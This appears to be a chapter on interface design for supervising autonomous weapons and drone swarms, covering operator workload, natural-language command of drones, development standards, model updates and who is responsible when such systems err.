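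An operator can also command a group as a whole. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the operator uses a touchscreen to draw where rovers should concentrate. The system turns her drawing into a map of how densely the rovers should cover each area and sends it to a computer on every rover. She then watches their positions and some graphs to see how closely they match her drawing, and draws again if necessary. She doesn't have to steer any of the rovers, but she also doesn't choose which one goes where. That could matter a great deal with weapons, because one drone may carry a camera and another a warhead.

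Display by exception works well for a failed motor, which software can easily detect. But if a drone's software wrongly classifies a fuel truck as a launcher with high confidence, the drone is still following its plan, so no exception appears on the screen. The operator therefore needs a way to inspect drones that haven't raised an exception, as with the spot checks of low-ranked tracks.

How well an attention queue works also depends on its order. Suppose three requests arrive in quick succession. Drone 2 must turn back within 90 seconds because its battery is low, drone 5 needs a new radio channel within 60 seconds, and drone 6 will fire at a truck in 25 seconds unless the operator stops it. If she handles them in order of arrival at 20 seconds each, drone 6 fires before she reaches it. Sorting the queue by deadline lets her finish all three in time.

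Sorting the list by deadline fails when the operator doesn't have time to handle every entry. If drone 2 had to turn back within 22 seconds, it would be at the top, and the operator would still be dealing with its battery when drone 6 was about to fire. Designers should put a possible wrong attack ahead of a possible lost drone. Each entry should also show what will happen if the operator does nothing. If one entry reads "Drone 6: fires in 25 seconds" and another reads "Drone 2: flies home by itself", she can safely ignore the second.

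A second operator can give orders that conflict with the first operator's. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 students work in pairs to move objects with nine small robots. Each student used a tablet and could select a group of robots by drawing a loop around them. The researchers compared a display with no information about the robots to displays with labels on the robots, panels at the edge of the screen, or both. Students understood their partner's intentions best and reported the least effort when they had both labels and panels, but they trusted the system most with the panels alone.

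If both students commanded the same robot, it obeyed the later command. If a weapon followed the same rule, one operator's "attack" could cancel a "hold fire" that another operator gave a second earlier. A safer rule is that a hold stays in force until the person who gave it, or the commander, lifts it.

### More than 100 vehicles in the OFFSET exercises

The American defence research agency DARPA tested group control outdoors in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), at Army training sites built to look like towns. In the final exercise, one person, called the swarm commander, directed more than 100 ground and aerial vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, 2023) examines the commander's workload. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, was on one of the teams that built the swarms.

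The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the site and the vehicles in three dimensions. Adams, in an Oregon State University article, compares the job to being an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and makes small changes to it. After the commander chose a play, the vehicles found their own routes. They were cheap drones and rovers that scouted streets and buildings, where printed markers represented people and hazards. They carried no live weapons, so nobody had to decide whether to kill someone.

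Swarm commanders rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, they also wore sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate five components of workload, including mental effort and speech, and combined them into an overall figure. That figure often crossed the threshold for overload, but "just for a few minutes at a time", Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The commanders still completed their missions.

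This result surprised people who knew the earlier research. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in older studies, more ground robots had meant more workload and often worse performance. She added that aerial vehicles meet fewer obstacles than ground robots, which have to deal with kerbs. According to ZME Science, overload in OFFSET often came more from devising new tactics or reconsidering who should do what than from the number of vehicles.

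Fan-out can also explain this if we count the plays the operator supervises instead of the vehicles. If a hundred vehicles are carrying out four plays, she has four things to supervise. But this works only while the vehicles in a play need the same decision. If each of the hundred found its own possible target and she spent 20 seconds on each, she would need about 33 minutes.

A few minutes of overload are also more serious with weapons, because an attack that should not have happened can't be undone, whereas a scouting mission can recover from a slow decision. In three minutes, an operator could face eight decisions in a row, with 22 seconds for each.

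The claim that one person can control a swarm also needs some qualification. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the human work into five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the vehicles' health, a field operations officer and support staff. The swarm commander planned the mission but gave the vehicles no direct orders. An army that relied on OFFSET to justify assigning one soldier per hundred drones would probably have too few people. The exercises are good evidence that a trained person can direct a large group through plays, but they did not test whether that person would notice one vehicle about to attack the wrong target.

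### Interfaces that adapt to the operator's workload

Since overload comes and goes, designers might simplify the display only when the operator has too much to do. Such an interface needs a measure of workload and a rule for when and how to change the display. The measure can be heart rate, breathing, speech, pupil size, brain activity or job performance. Questionnaires are less useful because people usually fill them in afterwards. Researchers at Oregon State University describe wearable sensors whose readings go into seven models, one for each component of workload, such as visual or fine motor. They are also working on software to recognise which task a person is doing, so that the robot can adapt to it.

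In an invented example, the drone unit's software might estimate the operator's workload every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. If the estimate stays above 80 for 30 seconds, the screen hides routine messages and merges drones into groups. It returns to the normal display when the estimate has stayed below 60 for a minute. The gap between 80 and 60 keeps the display from switching back and forth.

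In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser found some support for adapting automation to the operator. People in a simulated reconnaissance mission had to identify targets, plan routes, answer messages and notice changes on a map. Software took over identifying targets either all the time or only when a person began to miss changes. People noticed more changes and reported less workload when the software helped only as needed. The software responded to the person's performance, which is easier to interpret than heart rate.

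Body sensors can register fear, heat or a run up the stairs as overload. If an operator is overloaded for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, a system that detects 90% of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the others would simplify her screen for about 22 minutes when she needed it and 46 when she did not.

A display that hides or groups information when its software rates the operator as tired can leave her unsure why something has disappeared. If drone 4 vanishes from the map, it may have crashed, lost its link or been merged into a group. She has to search for it to find out, which adds to the workload the display was meant to reduce. A plain message such as "Routine alerts hidden since 14:02: 12 waiting", with a button to bring them back, would help. Urgent alerts and planned attacks should stay in the same place in every version of the display.

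An adaptive system can also take over tasks. Switching automatically from approval to veto control risks the mode confusion described earlier, so it would be safer to have an overloaded operator's drones hold fire, or to pass some of them to a colleague. Longo adds that once an interface routinely reallocates tasks under high workload, the arrangement tends to become permanent, as organisations come to see it as the right way to divide the work and redefine people's roles around it.

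### Commanding drones in plain language

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a partner organisation and the US Navy launched a competition worth up to $100 million for software called an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The software is meant to turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet of vehicles. In the announcement (DIU, 2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said he wanted people to give orders in ordinary language instead of "clicking through menus", and to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

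Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) points out that speech leaves a soldier's hands and eyes free in combat. It also describes a related experiment in which a leader drone and three followers struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the military's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, said a human operator had designated the targets. A spoken order such as "take out those tanks" could fit either arrangement, so the interface has to show whether the drone or the operator is selecting the targets.

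According to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), one winning proposal paired an interface from Applied Intuition with control software from Noda AI. Unnamed sources said that a model from OpenAI would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting or operating the swarm. OpenAI called its involvement cursory. But a translation error can still change who gets attacked, for example if "north of the bridge" becomes "north bridge".

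Testing includes live trials, and evaluators consider whether the software reduces operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. That is a reasonable aim, but it would be more useful to measure how often operators noticed that the software had misunderstood them. As of 19 November, the Pentagon planned to publish results only when the competition ended (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)).

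### How an order becomes a plan

Similar software already exists for underwater vehicles. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes Word2Wave and OceanChat, research systems that use language models to turn instructions into structured mission plans. For a group of armed drones, the process might run as follows:

1. Speech recognition turns the operator's words into text.
2. A language model divides the text into fields, such as units, action, place, time and conditions.
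3. The software matches names to data, for example "Line Bravo" to a line on the map.
4. A planning program assigns each drone a task and a route, and checks them against the weapon's limits.
5. The screen shows the result, and the operator confirms or corrects it.
6. The drones receive the plan and acknowledge it.

Errors can occur at each of the first four steps. If speech recognition gets 98% of words right and its mistakes are independent, about 18% of ten-word orders will contain at least one wrong word. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, but hearing "fifteen" instead of "fifty" or missing a "not" could kill someone.

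Even a perfectly recognised order can be unclear. One sample order in the competition's guidance tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for new tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The answers in the last column are invented.

| Words | What they leave open | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold position" | Whether a drone should hover, which uses power, or land | Drones 1–5 land at the marked points |
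| "Conserve battery" | How much to keep in reserve | All return when charge falls to 30% |
| "A threat" | Which objects count | Armoured vehicles only |
| "Crosses Line Bravo" | Where the line is, and in which direction | Line drawn on the map, southbound only |
| "Unless" | What the drones should do then | Alert you and keep waiting; no attack |

The last row is the most dangerous case. The order doesn't state what should happen when a threat crosses the line, and a language model may fill the gap with an attack. The software should show every such assumption and never treat a missing instruction as permission to use force.

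The confirmation the operator receives also has to be based on the final plan. If the language model only rephrases her sentence, the confirmation may match what she meant while the drones receive something different. A separate program could instead display the routes, targets and conditions directly from the instructions that the drones will carry out. For an operator who can't look at a screen, it could read out the essentials, such as "Drones one to five, land and watch. No attack."

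Confirming orders takes time, and people who have to confirm every order soon stop reading what they confirm. Designers could require confirmation only when an order may lead to an attack, widen the area of operation or relax a limit. "Hold fire" should take effect immediately, because a mistaken hold is usually easier to correct than a mistaken attack. It also needs a physical button, since speech recognition may fail in battle noise.

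Jamming may also cut the drones off from the operator after they have accepted a plan. According to Breaking Defense, the competition's guidance requires the software to keep working when links are intermittent, and to show operators realistically what they can still control, "preventing false assumptions of control". If the operator sends a new order, the screen should list the drones that haven't received it and what they are still doing: "Nine of ten drones have the new order. Drone 4 is still attacking launchers in the northern area."

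## What interface designers do during development

A screen can list the drones that haven't received a new order only if every drone reports which orders it has. If engineers didn't build that reporting into the drones, an interface designer who joins the project later won't have the data for the list. Warnings about stale data, confirmations of stop commands and reasons for a classification also depend on data from radars, launchers and software. Other teams build these systems, often years before anyone designs the final screens.

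The table follows a programme that might produce the invented air-defence post. Real programmes repeat stages and run several at once.

| Stage | What the designer receives | What the designer contributes | What the designer hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The mission and likely threats | How long people need for each decision | A time budget and a provisional crew size |
| Division of tasks | A list of what the whole system must do | Who can do, support or check each task | A table of who depends on whom |
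| Requirements | Operators' questions and decisions | Testable rules for displays and for the data behind them | Requirements for the software, radar and launcher teams |
| Prototypes | Sample data and the software's known errors | Trials with operators | Revised requirements |
| Integration | Working radar, classifier and launchers | Checks that the screen matches what the system does | A list of faults and material for training |
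| Fielding | Complaints, logs and near misses | Visits to units and analysis of mistakes | Corrections to screens and courses |
| Updates | A retrained model or new sensor | A comparison of old and new errors | Advice on whether operators need retraining |

### What designers cannot repair later

A designer who arrives late can still improve wording, colours, layout and the order of alerts, but may be unable to show why the system changed a label. Suppose the post's classifier keeps only the latest label and score for each track. When track 27 changes from "unknown" to "hostile", the program overwrites the old values. A later program could work out what made the difference by running the classifier on the old and new data, but only if the engineers saved those inputs. Without them, no display can recover the reason, and any explanation it gives is a guess.

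Fixing some omissions from the screen requires new hardware. The screen can show "Launcher 2 stopped" only if the launcher reports its own state, which it can't do if it has a one-way link.

Giving operators more time is especially hard late in development. The supervisor at the post had 22 seconds for steps that took 28. At the concept stage, the designer can ask the radar team for another 1.8 kilometres of detection range to gain the missing six seconds. Once the army has bought the radar, the designer can only try to shorten the steps.

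Tom Keeley makes a similar case for records in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre. He argues that engineers must design systems from the start so that people can trace their decisions, because armies will want an answer within hours or days of a failure. He expects nobody will trace decisions if it is too slow or needs too much specialist knowledge. Keeley's company sells software for this purpose, but the overwritten label supports his argument.

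### Dividing the work

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better, and designers have used such lists ever since to assign fast calculation to machines and judgement to people. But giving a task to a machine can create a new one for a person. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett point out in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014) that when a machine does a task and a person answers for the result, the person has to monitor the machine. When the software at the post identifies 40 aircraft, the supervisor has to check 40 labels. A designer who leaves this work out of the task list will underestimate the size of the crew needed.

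Before dividing the work, a team can also ask which decisions it should hand to a machine. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) sorts the risks of delegating decisions to machines into categories, as a step towards turning ethical principles into engineering requirements.

Coactive design starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, whose properties of observability, predictability and directability appeared earlier, set out the method in *Coactive Design* (2014). Designers break the work into small steps. For each step, they rate whether the main performer can do it reliably, can do it but sometimes fails, needs help, or can't do it. They then rate whether a partner could make the work faster or more reliable, must help, or can't help. They repeat the ratings with the roles reversed. Part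 of a table of these ratings for the post might look like this, with the software as the main performer:

| Step | Software | Supervisor | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an aircraft | Sometimes fails | Can't help | A mark on tracks with weak radar contact |
| Identify it | Sometimes fails | Can make it more reliable | The evidence, and a way to correct the label |
| Learn that a flight is late | Needs help | Must help | A place to enter the delay, which the classifier then uses |
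| Judge whether orders allow an attack | Can't do it | Must do it | The orders, the predicted impact and the time left |

The third row is easy to overlook. A supervisor who learns by phone that a flight is late can stop one launch, but if she can't enter that information into the software, it may propose the same attack again 20 seconds later.

Johnson's team used coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. The team won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the 2015 final. These results are encouraging, but the team's excellent engineers may also have contributed to them, and the robots' tasks, such as opening doors and turning valves, were different from those of autonomous weapons.

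A hypothetical case in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, illustrates what such a table could reveal about a weapon. An operator flies a drone that can track an armoured vehicle and complete the attack on its own if jamming cuts the link. Its software can't tell friend from foe, so she keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops, and a teammate confirms that none are near the target. The working group asks what the drone would do if it lost the vehicle in a dust cloud, and whether it would search for the same one or pick another. A coactive table would show that the drone sometimes fails at this step and that the operator can't help because the link is down, so the designers would have to decide before the flight what the drone should do.

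### What soldiers and junior officers ask for

The international standard ISO 9241-210 describes human-centred design as a cycle of four activities. Designers study the users and their surroundings, specify what the users need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs. They then return to whichever activities the evaluation shows need more work. Task analysis is part of the first two activities.

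Designers can begin by asking users what they need. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, collected after field exercises and online. The soldiers wanted a weapon to show its status, its output and how it reached that output. They wanted control throughout an attack, including an emergency stop, and they wanted to know how often the system had succeeded and failed in similar missions. They cared just as much about weight, battery life and ruggedness, because they would judge the weapon as a whole.

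Some of the soldiers' answers would be dangerous to use as design requirements. On average, soldiers said that software should be 70–80% confident before they acted on its output. But in free-text answers, soldiers demanded at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance of friendly fire. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the confidence questions covered several steps of an attack, and only 22 soldiers answered one version and ten the other. Still, a designer who set a firing rule at 75% confidence could produce a weapon that soldiers would reject. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend asking simpler questions of people who have just used a particular system.

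In a 2021 study, Galliott and Wyatt, of the University of New South Wales, examined how design factors affect junior officers' attitudes to autonomous weapons. Five of the factors were general, such as ease of use, how the user feels about the system, and how well the user understands it. Another five were things an interface could provide:

- who authorised the robot's actions
- a description of its planned actions
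- the level of risk it will accept when choosing targets
- confirmation that it has understood a command
- its confidence in its decisions.

The study concluded that making the system's decisions robust, transparent and reliable, and letting supervisors monitor it meaningfully, would be larger barriers to trusted use than ease of use or officers' attitudes toward autonomous weapons. This suggests that a designer with a limited budget should fund evidence and confirmation features before polish. But the study concerns attitudes, and officers may trust a weapon more because it displays a confidence figure yet still fail to notice when that figure is wrong.

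*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports their earlier survey, conducted in 2019, of more than 800 Australian officer cadets about deploying alongside robots. The cadets' attitudes depended strongly on what the robot was allowed to do. A slim majority, 51.7%, were willing or somewhat willing to deploy if the robot could use force through preprogrammed decisions in a defined area. Support was lower still for a robot that met common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. Galliott and Wyatt write that a significant majority would refuse to deploy with one, but by their figures about 47% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling (48.2% in the army, 50% in the air force and 41.9% in the navy). They seem to reach a majority only by counting the undecided.

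Targeting accuracy was an important concern for more than 86% of the cadets, loss of human control for 75.5%, and accountability for only 59.4%. Almost all the cadets were aged 18 to 24 and had not yet commanded anyone, so their answers describe what future officers expect rather than what experienced supervisors need.

### People who never touch the interface

Fewer than 12% of the cadets thought that reducing harm to enemy combatants was an important benefit of autonomous weapons, while 83–89% said the same of reducing harm to civilians and to their own and allied forces. An interface based only on such answers might give an operator no way to notice that an enemy soldier is surrendering, even though the law protects soldiers who surrender.

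Value-sensitive design is meant to correct for this by including people who don't use a system but are affected by it. *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), by Batya Friedman and David Hendry, describes a process in which designers identify who is affected and which values are at stake, study how those people understand the values, and examine how technical choices support or hinder those values. For the post, the people affected include airline passengers and residents who live where wreckage may fall. Concern for the residents could lead designers to require that the screen show the predicted wreckage area before every launch.

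The second kind of work is difficult for weapons because designers can't interview the civilians of a future enemy. Values also conflict: waiting longer protects passengers but exposes the people at the airfield, and the method doesn't determine how much risk each group should bear. Designers can describe the options and their consequences, but a government or commander should choose between them. Even when manufacturers agree on a value, they may design for it differently. Two may both claim to provide accountability, one by logging every button press and the other by saving everything the operator could see when she pressed it, but only the second record would help an investigator judge her decision.

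### Human systems integration and its standards

A designer who finds that operators misread the mode panel can redesign it, lengthen the training course or add a second operator. Engineers compare such options in human systems integration, the discipline of fitting a system to the abilities, training and numbers of the people who will use it. Pentagon policy divides it into seven areas: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and occupational health, survivability, and habitability. Without someone responsible for the whole, each office can save money by passing a problem to another. If the software team doesn't fix a confusing panel and 500 operators a year each need two extra days of training, the army pays for 1,000 extra days every year.

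The best-known estimate of the savings from human factors work comes from Harold Booher's *Human Factors Integration* (1997), which reports that such work on the US Army's Comanche helicopter cost about $75 million and would avoid about $3.3 billion in later costs. The army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before it entered service, so nobody could check the forecast.

Two American standards put human factors engineering into contracts. MIL-STD-46855 covers the contractor's work and MIL-STD-1472 covers the product.

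Under MIL-STD-46855, a contractor analyses the system's functions and divides them between people and equipment, applies human engineering during design, and tests the result. For critical tasks, the analysis covers the information the operator needs, what is available to her, the decision she must make, the time she has, and the feedback on whether her action worked. Comparing the information she needs with what is available would show that the reason for track 27's label is missing, while engineers could still record it.

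MIL-STD-1472 contains detailed design rules for controls, displays, labels, alarms, workspaces and computer interfaces. Long-standing rules call for displays that give operators only the information they need for a decision, in a form they can use without calculation or conversion. Such rules should prevent altitude readouts like those on the Vincennes. Operators should also be able to tell at once when a display has failed. The standard covers the size, brightness and arrangement of a warning much more thoroughly than whether a learned classifier had good grounds for it, so a display could meet every legibility rule and still label an airliner "hostile".

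Both standards bind a contractor only as far as the contract cites them, and officials can leave parts out. During procurement reforms in the mid-1990s, the Pentagon turned the predecessor of MIL-STD-46855 into a non-binding handbook. It became a standard again in 2011.

### From a question to an acceptance test

The supervisor's question about track 27 can pass through the whole programme. All the figures in this example are invented.

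| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Operator's need | "Why did this track change identity?" |
| Requirement | Within one second of any change, the interface shows the old and new identity, the time, the main cause and its source |
| Data field | Track number, time, both labels, both scores, the inputs that changed, the original sensor, the software version, and whether a person or a program made the change |
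| Screen element | "Track 27: unknown → hostile, 14:02:10. Left air route. Source: own radar." |
| Software test | Testers change one known input, and the record names that input |
| Operator test | Operators state the cause correctly within five seconds in at least 90% of trials |

The difficult part of the requirement is finding what caused the label to change. The software can look for the cause by restoring one changed input at a time and rerunning the classifier. If the label returns to "unknown" only when the aircraft's position is restored to its route, leaving the route was the main cause. If no single input brings back the old label when restored, the screen should say "Several causes" and list them, because naming one main cause would mislead the supervisor. The designer and the software team have to agree whether the computer can do these extra runs within a second.

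Storage is unlikely to be a problem. If each of 40 tracks changes identity every ten minutes, the system makes 5,760 records a day, which take up less than six megabytes at one kilobyte each. Asking late for the cause of each change to be included is more expensive. If the message that carries labels from the classifier to the display has no room for a cause, engineers have to change the message and retest every program that reads it.

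The designer should also set a separate pass mark in the operator test for changes where the radar has swapped two aircraft, so the new label belongs to the wrong one. In these cases the supervisor has to stop the system. Suppose 12 operators each see 20 changes, or 240 in all, and 60 of these are swaps. If the only pass mark is 216 correct answers overall, the operators could explain all 180 ordinary changes, miss 24 of the 60 swaps and still pass.

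### Prototypes, integration and first use

Designers can test a display before the classifier exists by having a person secretly play its part. However, people make different mistakes than classifiers do. A person may confuse two similar aircraft but won't call a balloon a helicopter with 91% confidence. Designers should therefore give the person a script that includes missing data, delays, and errors based on those that real classifiers make.

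In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen repeats a warning from systems engineering that developers can demonstrate almost anything if they idealise the conditions enough. A prototype that always receives clean data will make the interface seem better than it is. Prototypes still let designers drop bad ideas without spending much on them, as the US Navy did with a comparison display that its officers disliked.

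Integration exposes faults that no team could find alone. Suppose the launcher sends "40 seconds to launch" and the message takes three seconds to reach the screen. The display starts at 40 when only 37 seconds remain. If the launcher instead sends the exact time of launch, and all the computers keep the same time, the display can calculate the time left correctly despite the delay.

Interface faults that aren't fixed before a system is fielded can be deadly. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The crew had unintentionally transferred steering to another station on the bridge and believed they had lost steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed poor oversight and training, but it also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the operators' errors more likely. The Navy later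 asked crews what they wanted, and many asked for physical throttles. It decided to refit its destroyers, at far greater cost than if it had asked crews during the prototype stage.

### When an update changes the machine's mistakes

Operators learn where their software goes wrong, but retraining the model can make that knowledge obsolete. The TAID Working Group expects new versions of a drone's software to behave differently and says operators will have to adjust their expectations through training.

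In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues had people work with a simulated adviser and learn when to overrule it. An update that made the adviser more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where the adviser used to be right.

The post shows how this can happen. The old classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 tracks, all near a busy airport. The supervisor knows this and checks the labels there. She catches nine in ten of the errors, so five get past her. The new classifier mislabels only 30 tracks, ten near the airport and 20 over open sea, where she has learned to trust the labels.

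| | Errors near the airport | Errors at sea | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| New classifier | 10 | 20 | 21 |

The software's accuracy has risen from 95% to 97%, but she now misses four times as many errors. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 930 out of 950, or about 98%, but a single score can't show that all 20 new errors are in the place she doesn't check.

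Engineers can train the new model to avoid such errors by minimising

L + λD,

where L measures all its errors, D counts only those on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much extra weight the latter receive. Raising λ protects what operators have learned but may give up some overall accuracy.

When a model is updated, interface designers need to find out where the new version makes errors and tell the operators. "Version 8: fewer errors near the airport, more over the sea" is more useful than "improved accuracy". The display should also restart its record of past performance, because "19 of the last 68 flags were hostile" describes the old model. If new errors appear where operators have stopped looking, units should practise with recorded examples before the new version controls a weapon.

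Keeping one software version for a whole deployment avoids surprises, but if the enemy introduces a new decoy in the first week, the old classifier will keep attacking it. A reasonable compromise is to release urgent fixes only at the start of a shift, and to return affected types of target to approval control until the operators have practised. Changes to the screen need similar care, because moving a "hold" button by two centimetres can slow operators down more than a new colour scheme speeds them up.

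### Why designers lack the people and data they need

Interface designers need realistic threats, sensor errors and rules for opening fire to judge a display well, but much of this information is secret. A designer without clearance may have to use invented data, and the prototype will then lack the ambiguous cases that matter. Secrecy also limits outside checks. Keeley expects that humanitarian organisations won't get access to a detailed audit of a weapon's decisions. There is little public evidence of how often secrecy has led to a poor interface, partly because the failures would also be secret.

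Experts took part in a minority of the transparency experiments described earlier, and the Navy tested its decision aid with only eight teams. Experienced crews are busy, and their units must do without them while they work with a designer. Designers can use students to find unreadable labels and confusing menus, and save operators for questions that need military knowledge. Former operators are easier to reach, but they may remember older equipment.

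Contractors may have little reason to do more than the contract requires. If the contract specifies detection range but says only that the interface must be "easy to use", a contractor who spends money on helping operators understand the system gets no credit for it at the acceptance test. Keeley also warns against letting the hardware supplier write all the software that governs a weapon's decisions. He would separate the decision rules from the rest of the program so that military staff could manage them. This works for written rules, but staff can't edit the millions of weights in a learned classifier in the same way.

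The division between model and display teams also causes problems outside the military. For *Solving Separation-of-Concerns Problems in Collaborative Design of Human-AI Systems through Leaky Abstractions* (2022), Hariharan Subramonyam, Jane Im and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations. In ordinary software, designers can specify a screen and leave engineers to build what lies behind it. The interviewees found that with AI, this split hid information each side needed, so they invented informal ways to share it. On a weapons project, the two teams may work for different companies, which makes informal sharing harder. A shared list of the classifier's errors, with examples, would be a good start.

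### Are designers responsible for what the weapon does?

Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it may be unfair to blame the designers of a truly autonomous weapon for an attack they could neither predict nor control, especially if they disclosed the weapon's limits. He compares them to parents, whom we don't blame for what their grown children do. Since he thinks the commander and the machine can't fairly be blamed either, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

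In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A designer who knows that the screen doesn't show which mode the system is in could be such a person. The danger is that nobody understands the whole system, because only the model team knows the model's errors and only the display team knows the operators.

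Schraagen goes further in treating design as a form of control. He regards the weapon as operating within human boundaries because people set its target parameters, limits and tests before it is activated. He also treats human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning, and compares blaming the person who releases the weapon to blaming a nurse for a mistake caused by how the hospital organises its work. This view of error is a useful correction to the reprimand that an army board recommended for the Patriot director. His argument is less convincing as an account of control over a particular attack, because a programmer who specifies what a tank looks like hasn't judged whether the tank in front of the weapon is carrying wounded soldiers.

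Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A designer can deliberately put an operator in this position by adding a button marked "I have verified this target", which moves blame to her without giving her any way to verify it. The designer then bears some responsibility for the result, even if every word on the screen is accurate.

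Designers seem most responsible for faults they could foresee and fix, such as a display that hides the system's current mode. They are less responsible when they warned of a fault and someone with more authority accepted it. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* identifies human responsibilities throughout a system's life, which offers a way to establish who accepted the fault.

American courts have been reluctant to hold contractors liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is protected from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers it knew about but the government didn't. The last condition gives companies a reason to report bad interfaces.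 In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed claims by families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, including those against companies that had helped build Aegis. Neither ruling settles the moral question, but together they mean that fear of lawsuits gives designers' employers little reason to protect the people a weapon might hit by mistake.

### Should designers be able to block a release?

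The main argument for letting designers veto a system's release is that they are often the first to know that operators misunderstand a display, and managers with deadlines may release it anyway. The main argument against a veto is that designers see only part of the risk. Withholding a flawed air-defence system from a city under attack may lead to more deaths than sending it, and elected governments are accountable for that choice in a way that a company's employees are not.

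Giving an employee formal authority may not be enough. Boeing had engineers whose job was to check designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. According to a congressional committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, 39% of those who answered a 2016 internal survey perceived potential undue pressure. The report also describes an alert that was meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed but didn't work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in the meantime, though investigators didn't blame the missing alert alone.

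Designers can also refuse to work on a weapon. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract expire. But other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the system that American forces use today.

Interface designers could have a formal right to object, which is weaker than a veto but less drastic than resigning. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, an official must accept each remaining hazard in writing. The more serious the hazard, the more senior the official must be, and a representative of the users must also agree to accept the most serious ones. Programmes could treat a failed test of operators' understanding as a hazard under this standard. The designer would record what operators misunderstood and what might happen as a result, and someone outside the contractor would have to accept the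 hazard in writing before the weapon entered service.

Suppose operators at the post miss 24 of the 60 swapped tracks and the army needs the system next week. The designer recommends against release. A general accepts the risk for 60 days, on condition that the system must still get an operator's approval before engaging anything that could be a crewed aircraft. Operators are warned about swapped tracks, the software team has a deadline to fix the problem, and the general is on record as having made the decision.

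## Official requirements and tests of operator understanding

Governments have published requirements for weapon interfaces for more than a decade. The public texts use words such as "understandable" and "transparent" but contain no pass marks, so test teams have to set their own. Without a pass mark, poor results in a test of operators' understanding cannot delay a weapon.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

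The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has some of the most specific public wording on operator interfaces. It requires an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", provide transparent feedback on the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so they apply under both approval control and veto control.

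The 2023 text replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which contained most of the same rules. The differences relevant to interfaces are small but useful.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable to trained operators | Required, with no example | Required, for example by clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform |
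| Feedback on status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Technology and data sources | No such rule | Transparent to relevant staff, who must also be able to audit and explain them |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link | Must not attack targets that no operator selected | No separate rule, though the definition of "semi-autonomous" still implies it |

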